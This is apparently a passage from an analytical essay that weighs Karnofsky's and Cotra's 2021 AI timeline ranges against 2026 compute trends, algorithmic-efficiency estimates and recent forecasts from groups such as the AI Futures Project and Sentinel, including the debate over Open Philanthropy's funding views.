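In December 2025, Yudkowsky complained that Open Philanthropy had made that mistake. He believed the foundation had based its funding decisions on a median timeline of 30 years or more and a low estimate of the danger, and had promoted these views at the expense of better ones. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the foundation's view and would affect the chances of a grant for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Astral Codex Ten had also expected in 2022 that the report would affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial sums. He would not accept tolerance of dissent within the foundation as evidence.

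The former CHAI researcher partly agreed, and thought a median of about 30 years was reasonable if one had to attribute a single belief to Open Philanthropy around 2020. But the researcher thought the median made little difference to grants for technical work, because people usually want to prepare for the early dates, when their work can have the most influence. The researcher also remembered asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the foundation didn't want the people it funded to adapt their views to its own.

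Another participant in the thread went further and said that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. The participant quoted Karnofsky, who had written in 2016 that he put the chance of very advanced AI within 20 years above 10%, and that AI would otherwise have been a lower priority for him. That argument, made four years before Bio Anchors, depends on a minimum probability rather than a median.

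Karnofsky replied similarly. He repeated his 2021 ranges and said that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had been "plenty to motivate urgent action". Between 2016 and 2022, he had spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He conceded that his timelines may have been bad, since he now puts the chance of TAI by about 2031 above 50%. He also conceded that Kokotajlo had been more correct in their 2021 exchange. But he didn't accept that this made the decisions bad. In his view, many people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and following them would often have made things worse.

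These are mostly recollections by people defending their own work or that of colleagues, and the participants didn't go through the grants one by one. Still, the 2016 statement is good evidence that a lower limit on the probability, rather than a central date, justified the foundation's interest in AI. It is weaker evidence of how the foundation chose between applicants, which was what concerned MIRI.

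Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence and rejected it. He compared Open Philanthropy to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces, as others start towards the lifeboats, that the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within a week. Karnofsky meant "at least 10%" as a reason to act, but Yudkowsky thought people heard an expert estimate of 10% and relaxed. If so, readers can mistake a lower limit for a best guess as easily as they mistake a median for one.

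Karnofsky made this easier by publishing his central figures in his September 2021 overview of AI forecasting, two months before he published the ranges.

A copy of the thread on the Effective Altruism Forum preserves other replies with names. Owen Cotton-Barratt saw the reports as honest attempts to work things out in public, where others could engage with them, and thought that mattered more than the awkwardness of a large funder publishing them. Yudkowsky agreed that the people at Open Philanthropy were earnest, but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to keep beliefs about timelines from drifting towards what funders and friends like to hear. Matthew Barnett thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for the economic transformation Cotra had forecast, though his own median was around 2045.

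Shorter forecasts were common in the same circles before Bio Anchors. In 2017, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, asked eight researchers there to draw their probabilities for AGI over time. Their medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and five of the eight fell between 2032 and 2035. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered people close to Open Philanthropy generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra's report projected.

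One participant in the thread described a private talk given in 2018 by roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared word would spread that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Two years later, anyone could read the 169 pages behind Cotra's median of 2050, while the people who expected AI sooner had published much less of their reasoning.

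## How the stated bounds compare with the evidence of 2026

Karnofsky gave ranges for 2036, 2060 and 2100, all of which are still in the future. His ranges also describe what a reasonable person could believe in 2021. A forecast outside them today, made with five more years of evidence, doesn't show that they were wrong then.

### Judging a range before its date

Evidence can still support or weaken a range in the meantime, most directly by testing the reasons behind it. In setting his ceiling for 2036, Karnofsky assumed, among other things, that compute for long-horizon training would be scarce, and people can check whether compute is growing as he expected. In January 2022, he also listed observations that would shorten his timelines, including a digital assistant about as reliable as a human one. Because he listed them in advance, he could not have chosen them to fit the result.

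Large changes in a forecaster's own probabilities are evidence too. A consistent forecaster can't expect her probability to rise on average, since she would then raise it immediately. If she starts at p, the chance that her probability ever reaches some higher value q is at most

p ÷ q.

Someone who gave TAI by 2036 a 10% chance in 2021 should have put the chance of ever raising that estimate to 50% at no more than 20%, or no more than 2% if she started at 1%. So if the evidence of 2026 justifies 50%, it counts against very low starting probabilities, even though TAI hasn't arrived. The argument fails if forecasters have raised their probabilities for bad reasons, such as copying one another.

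### The largest training runs against the anchors

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 (2025) as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times AlphaStar's total. Cotra's trends gave 4 × 10^26 FLOP as the most that anyone could afford in 2025, so her projection of physical compute was very close. This was partly luck, because compute became cheaper much faster than she had first assumed.

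According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. The training total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training on text, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

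The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, from Anthropic's strongest line of models, needed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a larger Anthropic run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27. Either guess changes the comparison with the anchors by at most half an order of magnitude.

Grok 4's training run used far more physical FLOP than Cotra's raw estimate of 10^24 for a human lifetime, but less than the central requirement of every anchor. The anchors refer to 2020 methods, so the comparison needs a correction for six years of better algorithms. At Cotra's rate, which halves the compute required every two years, methods are now 8 times as efficient as in 2020. At Epoch AI's rate of a threefold improvement each year, they are 729 times as efficient. The table applies each correction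 to a run of Grok 4's size and gives the remaining gap in orders of magnitude.

| Anchor | Central requirement (FLOP) | Gap with no correction | Gap if methods are 8 times better | Gap if methods are 729 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after trimming | 10^28 | 1.3 | 0.4 | passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
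| Long horizon | 10^38 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 14.3 | 13.4 | 11.4 |

Even with the larger correction, developers have passed only the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gives 5% of the weight. More than four-fifths of her probability is still on amounts of training compute beyond what developers can use today.

The correction could be larger or smaller than either column suggests. Annual efficiency gains of 1.5 times and 4 times, both of which appear in recent estimates, compound over six years to total gains of 11 times and about 4,000 times. The gain also depends on the scale at which methods are compared. In an invented example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), mixture of experts saves only about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If real methods behave like this, a 2026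 training run has no single equivalent in 2020 FLOP.

Cotra allows a few years for invention, so a project that began in 2020 might have found some of the methods that the 729 includes. Counting those methods as progress since 2020 makes the correction too large. Nobody has measured how many of them such a project would have found.

Existing AI systems don't rule out the short-horizon anchor. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective concludes that the anchor was too low because AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, yet it hasn't transformed the world. But Cotra's horizon is how soon a small improvement shows during training, not how long a task the model can do. The anchor also assumes a brain-sized network trained with over 10^31 FLOP at the median. Nobody has trained one, and systems trained with less compute can't refute the anchor by falling short of TAI.

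The comparison therefore gives little reason by itself to expect TAI within a year or two. If TAI does arrive that soon, its compute requirement was near the bottom of Cotra's distribution. Forecasters who expect TAI that soon mostly rely on how capable AI systems have become and how much they help with AI research.

### What forecasters expect in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has some of the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, forecast two milestones:

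- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.

All the group's forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

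Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 was less than 4%.

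They then estimate the date of SAR in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement along a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that researchers report from using AI gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7, has a median of February 2027, partly because it lets AI accelerate progress further.

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Outsiders also can't examine the evidence properly, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR reports that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

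The group's dates have also moved a lot. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months after that, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates will probably change again, in both directions.

Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. Croxton (2026) reported in November, in *'I was seriously wrong'*, that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

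Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's effects to arrive more gradually, though they give no dates. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

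They also doubt that AI is close to automating research. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended work and the tasks used in most tests, which have answers that are easy to check. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The AI Futures Project's simplest method extrapolates research judgement, so the two groups disagree about a quantity that further tests could measure.

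### How the milestones differ from TAI

SAR and TED-AI are defined by what AI can do, and TAI by its effect on the world. A company could have SAR for some time before the economy grew any faster. TED-AI is closer to TAI, but factories, power stations and clinical trials could still hold growth back.

Cotra's full definition narrows this gap, because it is based on how fast the economy would grow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. Slow adoption by cautious firms therefore doesn't prevent a system from being transformative in her sense, but physical limits and laws that make a use unprofitable do. So the argument about bottlenecks bears somewhat on when developers would build transformative AI, but more on when people would notice the transformation.

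### The ranges for 2100 and 2060

For 2100, Karnofsky could sympathise with probabilities between one third and 90%. The AI Futures Project and Sentinel give probabilities far above his minimum, and the more gradual view does not require a figure below it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the remaining forecasts of very late dates come mostly from people who expect current methods to lead nowhere. That expectation was always the best reason for going below one third, but it is harder to hold now that AI systems have kept improving for five years. Kaplan (2026) shows in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have also kept making smaller errors in predicting text.

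*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) cites a panel of 43 superforecasters who gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070. Those figures are cautious by current standards, but if the probability rises fairly steadily, they fit Karnofsky's ranges for 2060, where his minimum is 25%, and for 2100. They imply slightly less than his 10% minimum for 2036. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was 3.75% by 2070, far below his minimum for 2060.

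Recent history gives some reason to discount such low estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and superforecasters underestimated it most. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that run to 2070, but it covers the systems whose progress the forecasters with low estimates doubted.

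Both minimums look safe, though the early forecasts don't independently confirm them. Kokotajlo used Cotra's model for years, and most of these forecasters share her premise that something close to current methods will work, so a hidden obstacle could make them all wrong at once.

The same forecasts also make the upper limits for 2060 and 2100 harder to defend, though these limits receive less attention. In 2021 Karnofsky objected to a probability above 75% for 2060 because TAI didn't feel close, but to many forecasters it now does. Someone who gives TAI a 55% chance of arriving by 2031 can stay at or below 75% for 2060 only if she thinks that, if it hasn't arrived by 2031, it has at most a 44% chance of arriving in the next 29 years.

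She might think this if she believes a failure by 2031 would reveal a deep obstacle, or if she expects a long pause. Pauses are now a practical question. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures for this purpose but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on prediction errors alone. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown, while Karnofsky's ranges cover all scenarios for the century, including slowdowns.

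### The 50% ceiling for 2036

The ceiling for 2036 has held up worst. A forecaster who gives TED-AI a 50% chance before 2028, and allows eight more years for its effects, will usually end up above 50% for TAI by 2036. She can stay below 50% if she doubts that TED-AI would lead to TAI in time. Suppose she gives TED-AI a 70% chance by 2032 and thinks it would lead to TAI by 2036 in 70% of cases. Her probability of TAI by 2036 is then 49%. If she thinks TED-AI would almost always be enough, her probability is close to 70%.

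Todd's correction is too small to support the 50% ceiling. If SAR takes up to three times as long as the AI Futures Project expects, it still arrives around 2029 or 2030, several years before 2036. The more gradual view is a better reason to stay below 50%, because on that view AI may not be able to do open-ended research soon, and even if it could, the effects might not follow quickly.

Karnofsky's ceiling for 2036 rests on doubts about compute, data and new paradigms. He explicitly applies his discount for burden of proof only to his 2060 estimate, which it lowers by 10 to 15 percentage points. Even if a similar discount also lowered the 2036 ceiling, removing it would raise the ceiling only to 60% or 65%.

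Cotra's compute model originally supported the 50% ceiling. Her best-guess settings gave an 18% probability that enough compute to train transformative AI would be affordable by 2036, and her aggressive settings gave 45%. With the faster algorithmic progress that Epoch AI has measured, not every version of her calculation stays under 50%.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute of the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the total computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, so a rough projection can assume they grow 2.5-fold a year from now on. By mid-2036 the largest run would then use about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. If the price of compute keeps halving every two and a half years from its 2023 level, this run would cost around $20 billion, well within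 Cotra's limits on spending.

If algorithms also keep improving threefold a year, the run would be equivalent to nearly 10^38 FLOP in 2020 terms. That figure is about the median of the long-horizon anchor and far above the medians of the smaller anchors. About 70% of Cotra's distribution lies below it. Her ceilings on algorithmic gains would lower that share back to under half, but at the rate Epoch AI estimates, progress has already passed the lowest ceiling.

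The compute argument for the ceiling assumed growth rates that turned out to be too low. Karnofsky's point about data and environments still holds in a weaker form, for work that is hard to check. That is a reason for doubt about 2036, but it doesn't seem to make every probability above 50% unreasonable.

The 10% floor for 2036 has held up much better. It was the most likely of his three minimums to look reckless by now, but hardly anyone who follows AI closely would call it reckless.

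### The authors' own revisions

In 2022, Cotra moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. The new forecast still stayed under Karnofsky's ceiling, because a median of 2040 implies a probability below 50% by 2036. Cotra made this revision before most of the evidence in this section appeared.

Karnofsky went further in December 2025, when he put the chance of TAI by about 2031 above 50%. His probability for 2036 must therefore be higher than the maximum he could sympathise with in 2021. He evidently treats that maximum as a judgement about the evidence available then, and has since dropped it. Nothing he has said suggests that he has dropped the minimums.

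His change of mind is also a small test of the original figures. If his probability for 2036 had been exactly 10% in 2021, he should have expected at most a one-in-five chance of ever raising it to 50%. An outcome that unlikely isn't a serious failure, but it suggests he should have started nearer the top of his range. He may have done so, since he said "at least 10%".

### Credit for a bound that is far too late

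Suppose two forecasters both gave TAI a 70% chance of arriving by 2060, but one gave it a 10% chance of arriving before 2031 and the other gave it 50%. If TAI arrives in 2029, their 2060 forecasts will have been equally accurate, even though the second forecaster put five times as much probability on it arriving before 2031.

If TAI arrives before a soft upper bound, that counts in the bound's favor only against people who thought TAI would probably come later. Karnofsky gave TAI a 50% chance by 2060, at least 13 times the chance implied by the tournament superforecasters' 3.75% by 2070, though part of that gap reflects their stricter definition. An early arrival would not favor the bound over the view of Kokotajlo, who agreed with the bound and expected TAI much sooner.

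If TAI arrives around 2028, it will probably have taken something like 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is ten orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, so the anchor would have held as an upper limit. But a limit of 10^60 FLOP would have held too, so this would be very weak evidence that estimating the computation done by ancestral nervous systems was a good way to find one.

Forecasts of early dates can be compared by dividing the probability one gave to the outcome by the probability another gave. The table does this for 2036, with Cotra's best guess of 18% as the baseline. A ratio above 1 means the forecast would do better than hers.

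| Forecast | TAI by 2036 | Score if TAI arrives by 2036 | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, using Cotra's model with his own inputs | at least 50% | at least 2.8 | at most 0.6 |
| Survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky used | 20% | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| Cotra's best guess | 18% | 1 | 1 |
| Karnofsky's minimum | 10% | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Davidson's starting point | 8% | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| Tournament superforecasters | at most 3.75% | at most 0.21 | at least 1.2 |
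| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | below 1% | below 0.06 | above 1.2 |

The forecasts don't all concern the same event, and Kokotajlo's figure relies on his later recollection that his median was around 2030. But the differences in the third column are large enough to remain after some adjustment. If TAI arrives by 2036, Cotra's forecast will have been less accurate than that of Kokotajlo, who changed her inputs, and much more accurate than those of people who thought TAI was a distant prospect.

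Yudkowsky isn't in the table because he declined to give a distribution. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, which suggests he put much more probability on early dates than Cotra did. But a bet on extinction can't be converted into a probability of TAI by 2036 without guessing at the rest of his views.

If 2036 passes without TAI, the ranking would reverse, but the scores would be much closer. The most sceptical forecasters would beat Cotra by only about a fifth, because she also thought TAI was unlikely by then.
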